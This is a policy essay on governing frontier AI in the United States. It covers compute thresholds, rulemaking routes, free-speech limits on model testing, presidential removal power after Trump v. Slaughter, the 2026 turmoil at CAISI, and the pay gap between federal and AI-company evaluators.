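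The range in paragraph (e) should be wide enough to last as long as the power to use it. If the computation needed for a given ability halves each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, which is within the range. If that computation falls by two-thirds each year, officials would reach the lower limit in a little over four years and would have to ask Congress to extend the range.

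No single threshold will identify every dangerous model. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one with a fraction of the computation, and newer reasoning models use much of their computation when they answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training computation an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter for finding models to study more closely. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the designation shouldn't apply. Congress could add both options, with a right of appeal.

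### Procedures that set the pace

The draft requires the under secretary to change the threshold "by rule", which normally means notice and comment. The White House reviews an important rule before the agency proposes it and again before it becomes final, so the reviews and comment period alone can take 240 days.

The Paperwork Reduction Act is a less familiar source of delay. An agency needs White House approval before it can put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, but the steps they list total 268 once the White House's 60-day review is included. A reporting duty in a general rule would need approval even if the regulator oversaw only five developers, because federal regulations treat any such duty as if it applied to at least ten. Congress can exempt the regulator from this law and from White House review, and can shorten the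 comment period.

An agency also has faster routes, though some of them don't bind anyone.

| Route | What the agency has to do | Does it bind companies? | Usual challenge in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | Propose the rule, take comments and answer the important ones | Yes, all those it covers | The rule exceeds the statute, is arbitrary or ignores a serious comment. |
| Good-cause rule | Explain why prior comment is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest | Yes | There was no good reason to skip comments. |
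| Interim final rule | Put the rule into force, then take comments and revise it; this needs good cause or permission from Congress | Yes, until the agency replaces it | The agency had no right to act first, or ignored the comments afterwards. |
| Guidance | Publish its view of the law or how it plans to act | No | The agency treats the guidance as a binding rule. |
| Order to one company | Follow the statute's procedure, usually with notice, a chance to respond and written findings | Yes, but only that company | The evidence is too weak, the procedure was unfair or the agency lacked the power. |

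Good cause is a common exception. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office that agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But judges interpret the exception narrowly. In 2004 a federal appeals court accepted it for a rule that let officials take licences from pilots they considered security risks, because a delay could have left dangerous people with licences. A later court blocked the federal mask mandate for public transport, partly because health officials had not justified skipping public comment.

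The speed of AI development would probably not count as good cause for skipping public comment, since it would excuse the regulator from taking comments on anything. A newly discovered way of defeating the safeguards on several models would be a much better reason, particularly if publishing a proposal would reveal the method to attackers. Congress could avoid depending on a judge's view of the emergency by expressly allowing an interim change to the threshold that lapses after a year unless the agency has taken comments and adopted a final rule.

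Guidance suits test methods, which the staff may need to revise every few weeks. A developer can legally ignore guidance, but may not dare to if the same officials will soon decide whether to delay its next model. Dickinson warns that slow rulemaking pushes agencies towards guidance and informal enforcement, which are harder for the public to see and challenge. A quick procedure for making binding rules would give officials less reason to rely on them.

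An AI regulator would rely more on orders than a regulator overseeing thousands of firms, because there are only a few frontier developers. It could deal with an unusual fault by ordering one company to correct it. If the same fault kept appearing, the regulator should write a rule, because otherwise the first company to receive an order would bear costs that its rivals did not.

### Checks that make wide discretion acceptable

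Judges cannot repeat an evaluation of a frontier model, and most would not know whether the agency's staff had designed it well. Under administrative law, as Caputo (2025) describes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, a court can instead check whether officials looked at the whole record, followed the required steps and gave their real reasons rather than better ones invented after the lawsuit began. Published reasons also let outside experts point out mistakes that a judge would miss. If the evidence includes a working method of attack, the agency can publish a summary and give the court the rest under seal.

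A duty to report to Congress is useful but weak. Under the emergency law in the tariff case, Congress can end an emergency only by passing another law. A president who wants to keep the power can veto that law, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Dozens of these emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

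Expiry clauses work better because they put the burden on whoever wants to keep the power. But if the whole regulator lapsed after five years, a small group of senators could abolish it by blocking a vote to renew it. It is safer to let individual orders expire within weeks and the strongest powers within years, while reporting duties and the testing staff continue. Under paragraph (f) of the draft, for example, the threshold remains even if the power to change it lapses.

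Review dates prevent the opposite problem, a rule that stays in force because nobody reviews it. California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment of its definitions, but Maldonado considers this weaker than the EU law, which lets the Commission change the threshold itself. A review should end in a published decision, even if it is to change nothing. Someone affected by a missed deadline can then ask a court to order the agency to decide.

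Appeals have to be quick, because winning a lawsuit after a year is little use to a company whose model was off the market for six weeks. Congress could send appeals straight to one federal appeals court, allow sealed evidence and require a first ruling within, say, 14 days, instead of barring most early challenges as the FRONTIER Act would. The regulator's order could stay in force until that ruling, so a developer could not release a dangerous model merely by filing a lawsuit.

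### Companies, free speech and the case for narrower discretion

Critics of wide discretion worry that officials will misuse it. Dickinson argues that governments enforce technology laws selectively, against companies or people they dislike. A narrow rule gives officials fewer chances to do favours or act on grudges. It also lets a small developer find out what the law requires without hiring someone who knows the agency's staff.

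The argument about speech is newer. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software as such, or the text a language model produces. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to give AI development or its outputs some protection, though probably not a model's weights.

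If they are right, a duty to get approval before release would be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Courts distrust prior restraints because an official with unlimited discretion could refuse approval for political reasons. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing system may need: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

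Testing language models creates a further difficulty because evaluators usually judge text. If an evaluator fails a model for explaining how to make a biological weapon, a court may treat the test as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the restriction was narrow and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could succeed for biological weapons, citing a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups, even through training in peaceful conflict resolution. They are less confident about loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. They also accept that safety training can alter a model's political leanings, so a test aimed at dangerous conduct might change what the model says about other subjects.

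Most of these objections apply to unlimited discretion. The express delegation above gives developers a definite number at any given time and gives officials no say over a model's opinions. Congress could also forbid the regulator to consider political viewpoint at any stage. A fixed rule also harms some companies, such as the developers of ordinary models that a 2026 threshold would cover in 2030. Companies can face official discretion even without a statute, as the June 2026 export controls showed.

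The need for prompt decisions counts against requiring the regulator to test every model before release. If a shortage of staff created a four-month queue, a developer could argue that the delay itself was an unconstitutional restraint. A law that set a deadline for testing and allowed limited release once it passed would be easier to defend.

Dickinson's point about selective enforcement is harder to answer, because clear criteria for blocking a model don't stop an official from inspecting one company every month and its rival once a year. Congress could require inspections on a fixed schedule and make the regulator publish how many orders each developer has received. Beyond that, fair treatment depends on officials who will refuse an instruction to target a particular company and who can keep their jobs when they do.

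## Keeping the regulator independent when the president can dismiss its leaders

The head of the regulator is the official best placed to refuse an order to target one company. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much easier for a president to dismiss that person for refusing. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which for 91 years had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without cause. Congress can still make a regulator hard to silence or misuse, but only by other means.

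### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935, after Humphrey had died, the Supreme Court ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, so his estate could recover his pay. The justices reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the Constitution did not require the president to control it. Congress later created many more agencies on the same pattern.

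In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts began with the clause giving "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for their conduct only if he can remove them. Roberts found the same view in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court, and Roberts classed all three as executive power.

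An AI regulator with the powers in the 2026 bills would exercise executive power. Roberts wrote that an agency does so whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and ordering a company to delay a model's release would meet that definition. Calling the regulator a commission, or dividing its seats between the political parties, would not change this.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented with Justices Kagan and Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she argued that the Constitution has no provision on removing such officials, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. She also asked what the majority's logic meant for civil servants, who exercise some executive power too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports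 her warning that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that presidents would control it. Anyone drafting an AI law faces the same question. In the earlier model of delegation, Congress has a loss of 2 when it delegates to a bipartisan board that is 1 away from what it wants. If the board's members are replaced with people who are 3 away, the loss rises to 10, which is more than the loss of 9 from a fixed rule.

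Expiry dates on the regulator's powers also matter more since *Slaughter*, because without them Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto, to take those powers back.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve's board while she fought her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. Roberts held that courts may review whether a president had cause to remove a governor, and that Cook was entitled to see the evidence and respond before losing her job. He also held that her protection from removal is constitutional.

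Roberts relied on history, treating the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States. The founding generation had kept those banks out of presidential control because even a suspicion of political meddling with money could ruin a bank's credit. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented and would have struck down the Federal Reserve's protections under *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also dissented, writing of a "serious tension" between the two decisions.

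An AI regulator could make a similar policy argument. A president facing an election may be tempted to approve a risky model, just as he may be tempted to push for lower interest rates. Foreign governments also won't rely on American test results if they suspect that politicians have edited them. But the Court did not exempt every agency with a good reason to be independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and suggests that the Court might look for a Founding-era precedent before allowing another.

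The closest early parallel to an AI testing centre may be the Mint Board of 1792, which checked the metal in US coins. It is a poor precedent for independence because most of its members were cabinet secretaries, and Roberts concluded that the president could remove all of them from the board.

Congress could include removal protection anyway and hope that the Court changes its mind. In past cases the justices have usually struck out the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute in force, so the regulator would keep its powers but lose its independence. Congress could instead provide that the power to block models lapses if the protection is struck down. But then a president who wanted no regulator could eliminate the agency's main power by dismissing its head and winning the lawsuit. It is safer to grant only powers that Congress would accept in the hands of a president it distrusts.

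A self-regulatory organization would have the same problem. The one the White House considered in July would have answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president can now probably dismiss.

### What happened to CAISI

CAISI never had this protection, and its troubles began before the ruling. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026 and was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House stepped in to remove him, and that observers partly blamed the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,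 and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This became public only in October, when Reuters reported it, citing a senior Commerce official.

On 9 June, a week after Trump's executive order on frontier models, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government carried out the executive order. The evidence for the instruction came from unnamed sources.

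Budd (2026), a Republican senator, soon objected. He wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". Neither worked in the Commerce Department, which fits the later account of who was running the centre. Budd supported a large role for the National Security Agency, but argued that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

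The June pause was not complete. CAISI finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the main findings, including that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026). Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model.

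Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, gave Lutnick until 1 September to explain the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of a web page about testing agreements with developers, and the block on reports.

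Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report on 12 October. By 8 November, ABC News reported, CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had informally asked staff to report to one of its offices. If they are right, the October plan had changed who staff answered to before anyone put the change in writing.

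### The administration's reasons

A White House official blamed the October move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. This is plausible, since Transformer found that CAISI had tested Anthropic's models days before the June export controls but that its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Evaluators working closer to the president might have had more influence. Some people outside the government also thought the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

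Security can reasonably justify withholding some reports, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers can help an attacker. But it does not explain everything CAISI left out. Khanna cites reports that the centre dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, while still publishing findings on their hacking abilities. One would expect a policy based on security to withhold the hacking findings and publish those on propaganda and censorship.

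Critics suspect that the White House is protecting the industry or itself. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI. No public evidence shows that anyone altered a CAISI result, but outsiders can't check while the results are secret, so the suspicion will probably last until they are published.

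### Protections that Congress can still use

Senate confirmation is the most legally secure protection, because the Constitution provides for it. It lets senators reject a nominee who is unqualified or too close to a company. It offers little protection after that, since the president can dismiss a confirmed official the next day and appoint an acting one. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation. If the post had required it, Burns might have started with more political support, but he could still have lost the job in four days.

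A board now gives its members little protection from dismissal. It can still slow a bad decision if the law requires a quorum or a supermajority, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned such general procedural rules. Suppose a regulator has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to block a model. At least one member of the other party has to agree, but the president can dismiss both minority members. The three who remain then can't block anything if the statute requires four votes, but they can block a model on their own if it requires four-fifths of the members in office.

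Voting rules therefore do more to protect companies from hasty orders than to protect the public from neglect. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for much of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members. A president who would rather leave AI companies alone could disable an AI board in the same way.

Job protection for professional staff is less certain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the *Slaughter* majority used exceptionally broad language and made no exception for civil-service protections. The law firm Paul Weiss treats the question as open. Existing protections are also weaker than they look, because many federal employees who challenge a dismissal must appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and Trump has dismissed a member of that board too.

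Congress might give one senior evaluator slightly more protection from dismissal. The Court has twice allowed limits on the removal of certain "inferior officers", who work under a department head. The commerce secretary could appoint a chief evaluator for a fixed term, removable only for cause. The evaluator would certify test results but would not make policy or block models. The protection is more likely to survive in court if the job is narrow, though *Slaughter* has put even these older cases in doubt.

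Publication is a better subject for legislation, because a duty to publish does not depend on who holds the office. CAISI had no firm duty of this kind. According to Khanna, its instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models for propaganda came from the administration's own AI Action Plan and applied only "as appropriate". A statute could leave much less room:

> (a) The Director shall publish the results of each evaluation within 60 days of completing it.
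>
> (b) The Director may withhold a passage only if it is classified or would materially help someone cause a catastrophe, and shall publish a summary in its place.
>
> (c) The Director shall send each withheld passage, with reasons, to the responsible committees of Congress within seven days.
>
> (d) The Director shall publish with each result any instruction from outside the Center to change, delay or withhold it.

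Such a law would have made an order like the one reported in June unlawful as applied to ordinary results, and CAISI's staff could have cited the statute in refusing it. Congress could also specify who may sue over a missed deadline, although a court would still require that person to show an injury. Paragraph (d) is the most open to challenge, because presidents claim a right to confidential discussions with their subordinates.

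The draft leaves two other ways to avoid publication. A president has wide control over what the government classifies, and the June executive order already made the cyber benchmarks secret. Officials could also leave an evaluation unfinished, so the statute would need to require a completed evaluation of each major model.

Reports to Congress are legally safe, but they work only if someone in Congress cares enough to act. Budd and Khanna learned about the halt from the press. Under a duty to notify Congress, they would have learned about it sooner and had an official explanation to examine, but nobody would have had to answer their letters. From January, the Democrats who chair committees will be able to issue subpoenas, which Khanna could not do alone as a member of the minority.

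The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could investigate an order to suppress a report. The office has the power to examine documents, but its independence is weakly protected. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

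Funding a regulator outside yearly appropriations protects it from Congress but not from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. Such funding would not have kept CAISI's reports public either.

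### A testing body without executive power

Congress could also put the tests in a body that the president does not control. In *Slaughter*, the Court left room for independent agencies that help Congress with its own work and exercise no executive power. Roberts cited an earlier distinction between suing to enforce the law, which is executive, and gathering information to help Congress legislate, which need not be executive. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) says the opinion leaves open whether the president must be able to dismiss the heads of legislative-branch agencies.

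The Government Accountability Office already audits federal programmes for Congress and publishes its findings. A similar office for AI could evaluate frontier models, report to Congress and publish the results. A separate Commerce Department official, whom the president could remove, would decide whether to order a correction or block a release. The White House could still ignore the evaluators' findings, but it would find it much harder to stop them from being published.

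The main difficulty is getting access to the models. The testing office needs no power over developers who cooperate, but somebody has to compel those who don't, and an office that fined a company for refusing would be exercising executive power. The commerce official could require access on the office's behalf, but a president could then stop the tests by telling that official not to require it. Congress could use its own subpoenas instead, but they are slow to enforce. The evaluators would also need intelligence from agencies that answer to the president.

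Such an office would be more exposed to Congress, which closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending funding. It is also unsettled whether the president could dismiss the office's head. Trump has tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her stay in office during her lawsuit but did not decide whether the dismissal was lawful.

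The table rates each protection against a president who wants to control or silence the regulator.

| Protection | Legal safety | Practical force | Probable effect on CAISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | High | Moderate before appointment, low afterwards | The White House could still have removed Burns. |
| Board with quorum or supermajority rules | Fairly high for the rules, very low for members' tenure | Moderate against hasty orders, low against neglect | Little, because dismissals could have disabled the board. |
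| Staff protections | Uncertain | Moderate | Staff could have objected at less risk, but not published by themselves. |
| Duty to publish | High, apart from disclosing White House instructions | High for unclassified results | Most reports would probably have continued. |
| Inspector general | High for investigating, low for tenure | Low to moderate | An investigation might have established who gave the June order and why. |
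| Reports to Congress | High | Low unless a committee acts | Congress would have heard of the halt from CAISI itself. |
| Funding outside appropriations | High | Low against a president | None. |
| Testing body without executive power | Fairly high if it only tests and reports | High for publishing, none for enforcement | The White House could not have ordered the halt directly, though it might have limited access to intelligence. |

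A duty to publish gives the most protection for the least legal risk, and Congress could add one to the bill that would write CAISI into law and make the centre harder to abolish. According to Transformer, the bill would also require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, perhaps into an agency of its own within the Commerce Department. Moving the centre would not help much by itself, because the secretary and the president would still be in charge.

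### Britain and the European Union

Neither of CAISI's best-known counterparts is legally independent of the executive. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute guarantees its existence or its freedom to publish. Like CAISI, it cannot block a model. Its staff are civil servants. British law requires ministers to recruit them on merit, and the civil service code requires staff to be politically impartial.

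In practice, UK AISI has had more freedom to speak. It has published its own tests of how well open-weight models carry out cyberattacks. Transformer points out that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI released with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's record suggests that evaluators can work near the head of a government and still publish their findings, if that government wants them to. A new prime minister could decide otherwise, and no law would prevent it.

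The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which holds the legal powers and can direct the office's work. The Commission has some independence because the EU treaties forbid its members to take instructions from national governments. No single president or prime minister can dismiss them, although the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which may give its leaders reasons unrelated to safety to go easy on an American developer. The AI Act partly offsets this with a panel of independent scientists, who can formally warn the office about a dangerous model but can't force the office to act.

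Cooperation between governments may protect a testing body's findings better than its legal status does. When two governments test a model together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, neither can suppress the results alone unless their agreement gives it a veto.

### Whether presidential control is accountability

Roberts disputed the benefits of independence as well as its constitutionality. He argued that voters can punish bad government only if they know who is responsible, and he repeated the Court's earlier warning that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". He also doubted that officials protected from dismissal are free of politics, because an agency that does not answer to the president tends to answer to members of Congress instead. Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, Caruso (2026) argues more bluntly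 in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that officials such as the FTC's commissioners could set policy and bring cases with no meaningful check.

Gorsuch added that independence had never guaranteed expertise. Humphrey seems to have owed his seat to party loyalty and his ties to the lumber industry. Gorsuch also wrote that most policy involves a trade-off between values, even when experts make it. This supports letting people whom voters can hold responsible decide how much AI risk to accept.

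The accountability argument is much weaker for test results. Voters can't judge a president's decision to allow a model if the president has hidden the evidence that it was dangerous. Elections are also a crude check on a technical decision, because they come every four years and are decided on many other issues. A president in a second term can't run again, and the harm from a badly tested model may appear only after that president has left office.

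Both sides could accept a system in which the evaluators publish their findings and a presidential appointee decides what to do about them. If the appointee approved a model that had failed its tests, or blocked one that had passed, the law could require the appointee to publish a signed explanation within a few days. The president would still control the final decision, but voters and Congress would know what the experts had found.

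## Measuring the gap between public and private pay

A duty to publish evaluations achieves little unless the regulator employs people who can carry them out. AI companies want the same people and pay them more, but estimates of how much more vary enormously. One study puts the gap for technical workers in general at about $2,600 a year, while the best-known offer to a single AI researcher was reportedly worth over a billion dollars. Neither figure helps much in estimating what a regulator would have to pay an evaluator.

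### What the federal government can pay

The General Schedule has fifteen grades, each with ten steps. Employees get a base salary plus a percentage of it that depends on where they work. In 2026 that percentage is 33.94% around Washington, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), and 46.34% around San Francisco, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026). By law, no salary on this scale can exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists level IV at $197,200, up from $195,200 in 2025.

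This ceiling matters most in expensive cities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows that a GS-15 in Dallas reaches it at step 8. Applying the San Francisco percentage to the base rates in OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) gives a GS-15 there a starting salary of about $185,000, and the ceiling applies from step 3. Without the ceiling, step 10 would pay about $240,000. Pay therefore rises least with experience in the region where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters.

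Agencies can pay more for a small number of senior scientific posts. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists a range of $151,661 to $228,000 for agencies whose staff appraisal systems OPM has certified, and a maximum of $209,600 for other agencies. According to Newhouse's *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (2026), OPM made it easier in September for agencies to give bonuses of $25,000, although it had also recently capped the share of civil servants who can receive the top two performance ratings. A GS-15 employee at the pay ceiling who won such a bonus would receive $222,200 in total.

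Salary and bonuses together are also capped at level I of the Executive Schedule, or $253,100, for General Schedule staff. For senior scientific staff in certified agencies, the cap is $292,300, according to the Federal Register (2026). Special pay authorities allow more in a few cases. OPM's director concedes the need for them in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), writing that even $253,100 has not kept pace with private pay for certain exceptional skills.

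### What AI companies pay

The pay gap grows as the comparison narrows from technical workers in general to the staff of frontier AI companies. *Compensation and Benefits for Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Workers* (Edwards, McCollester and colleagues, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared federal and private employees across these fields. After adjusting for observable differences between the two groups, it found that private workers earned only about $2,600 a year more. Federal employees also worked shorter hours and were more likely to have benefits. The data sets define income differently, so the exact figure is uncertain, but there is no sign of a huge gap for the typical federal scientist or engineer.

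The gap is clearer for AI jobs. Makridis and Alterovitz, in *AI in the US Public Sector vs. Private Sector*, used job postings from 2017 to 2023 and found that advertised salaries were roughly 50% higher in the private sector. Private employers advertised significantly higher salaries in eight of the ten AI occupations most common in government. They also tended to pay more for jobs that required AI skills than for other jobs in the same occupation, which public employers did less consistently. Postings are good evidence of what employers will offer outside applicants, but they usually leave out shares, and most of these came from ordinary businesses rather than frontier developers.

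The median software engineer at AI companies earns over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares.

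Company accounts suggest even higher pay. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month. At that rate, it would spend about $1.28 million per worker over a year, more than six times the General Schedule ceiling.

Private-sector recruiting experts interviewed for a RAND study were emphatic that federal pay was too low, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*. One said their company paid software engineers more than any GS-15 or member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers, could legally earn. Such interviews can't establish the average pay gap, but recruiters know which offers candidates turn down.

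### Making the comparison fair

The most common mistake is to compare a company's total pay with a federal salary. Levels.fyi normally counts shares and bonuses as well as salary. Its $500,000 figure is 2.5 times the General Schedule salary ceiling, but only about twice the limit on a federal employee's total pay. Few federal employees get near that limit, so a fairer comparison is with the $222,200 that a very good GS-15 would receive including a large award, which makes the ratio about 2.3.

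Shares are harder to value. Suppose a company offers an evaluator $300,000 a year in salary and $400,000 a year in shares. The stated value of the offer is $700,000 a year, but shares in a private company may be impossible to sell for years and may lose their value in the meantime. An evaluator who values the shares at half their stated price would compare the federal salary with $500,000.

For Anthropic's staff, this discount may soon shrink. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026), and a listing could let some employees sell shares they have already earned (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). The same offer would then be worth more to a candidate, and the pay gap would widen even without raises. A listing could also help the government recruit a little, because some people would become rich enough that pay no longer matters in choosing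 their next job.

Anthropic's $1.28 million is a mean, and a few very large packages can pull a mean far above what most people earn. If nine employees cost $500,000 each and a tenth costs $8.3 million, the mean is also $1.28 million. The figure is also based on the staff bill, which normally includes payroll taxes and benefits that employees don't see as income, and this makes pay look higher than it is. However, private companies often leave share awards out of the bill until a listing makes them payable, which makes pay look lower.

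Record offers are the least useful evidence of the pay gap. The America First Policy Institute cites a reported offer of up to $1.5 billion from Meta. Press accounts at the time described a package spread over at least six years that depended on bonuses and the share price, and Meta disputed those accounts. Even if they were right, the offer was to one unusually sought-after researcher, and a regulator does not need to match it to hire a good evaluator.

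But the median software engineer's pay may be too low a benchmark. Many engineers at AI companies build billing systems or phone apps, and thousands of other people could do their jobs. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model or designed a test for dangerous abilities that the model's developer took seriously. They can probably earn more than the median, although there are no good public data on their pay. Other capable evaluators come from universities and non-profits, where salaries are much lower. Recruitment depends on the best offer each candidate could get elsewhere, so a federal salary that is far too low for some candidates can still be a raise for others.

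### Three jobs compared

Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a hypothetical but plausible example of the pay gap for a junior engineer. A mid-tier technology firm offers a recent data science graduate $145,000, plus shares and a signing bonus, while the Pentagon advertises a GS-7 post at $55,000. The firm's salary is 2.6 times the Pentagon's, and a frontier company would probably offer more.

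That ratio overstates the long-run difference, because junior federal professionals are often promoted quickly. With a master's degree, the graduate could start at GS-9, which pays about $70,600 in Washington. Someone who starts at GS-7 and is promoted each year can reach GS-12 after three years and earn about $102,400. The company's original offer is only 1.4 times that salary, though the company would presumably have given raises too.

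A senior evaluator's pay has less room to rise. The calculation below compares the GS-15 ceiling plus a $25,000 award with the median private-sector engineer's $500,000, which is used for lack of a better figure.

The cleanest comparison for a research lead is between OpenAI's advertised $555,000 and the $228,000 maximum for a senior scientific post. This leaves out shares, which are probably a large part of OpenAI's package. Comparing what each employer spends per person includes them. The federal government limits salary and bonuses to $292,300. If pension contributions, insurance and payroll taxes add a third of the $228,000 salary, or $76,000, the government spends about $368,000 on its best-paid scientist. Anthropic spends an average of $1.28 million per employee.

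| Job and measure | Federal government | AI or technology company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer, starting salary | $55,000 | $145,000 | 2.6 |
| Senior evaluator, yearly pay including bonus and shares | $222,200 | $500,000 | 2.3 |
| Research lead, salary only | $228,000 | $555,000 | 2.4 |
| Research lead, employer's total cost | $368,000 | $1,280,000 | 3.5 |

The last ratio could be wrong in either direction. A research lead should cost a company more than its average employee, but a few very large pay packages may raise that average. Ratios also don't show the dollar amounts. The junior engineer gives up $90,000 a year by choosing the government, the evaluator about $278,000 and the research lead at least $327,000, before counting any shares.

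### Pensions, hours and job security

Federal employees get a pension that few technology companies offer. The annual pension is 1% of the employee's average salary over their three best-paid consecutive years, multiplied by their years of service. An evaluator who spends thirty years in government and finishes at the pay ceiling would get at least $59,000 a year for life, largely protected against inflation.

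The pension gives career officials a good reason to stay but gives outsiders little reason to join, because it is worth far less to someone who comes for a few years, as many AI specialists would. Five years of service, the minimum needed to qualify, would earn someone at the pay ceiling a pension of $9,860 a year from the age of 62. A person who left government at 35 would wait 27 years for the first payment, by which time 3% inflation would have reduced the pension's value to about $4,400 a year in today's money. They would also have contributed around $43,000 from their salary.

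Shorter hours may be worth more. If the company engineer works 60 hours a week and the federal evaluator works 40, the ratio of company to federal pay falls from 2.3 to 1.5 when measured per hour. That might attract a parent of small children, but it would not attract a 25-year-old who would work 60 hours in either job.

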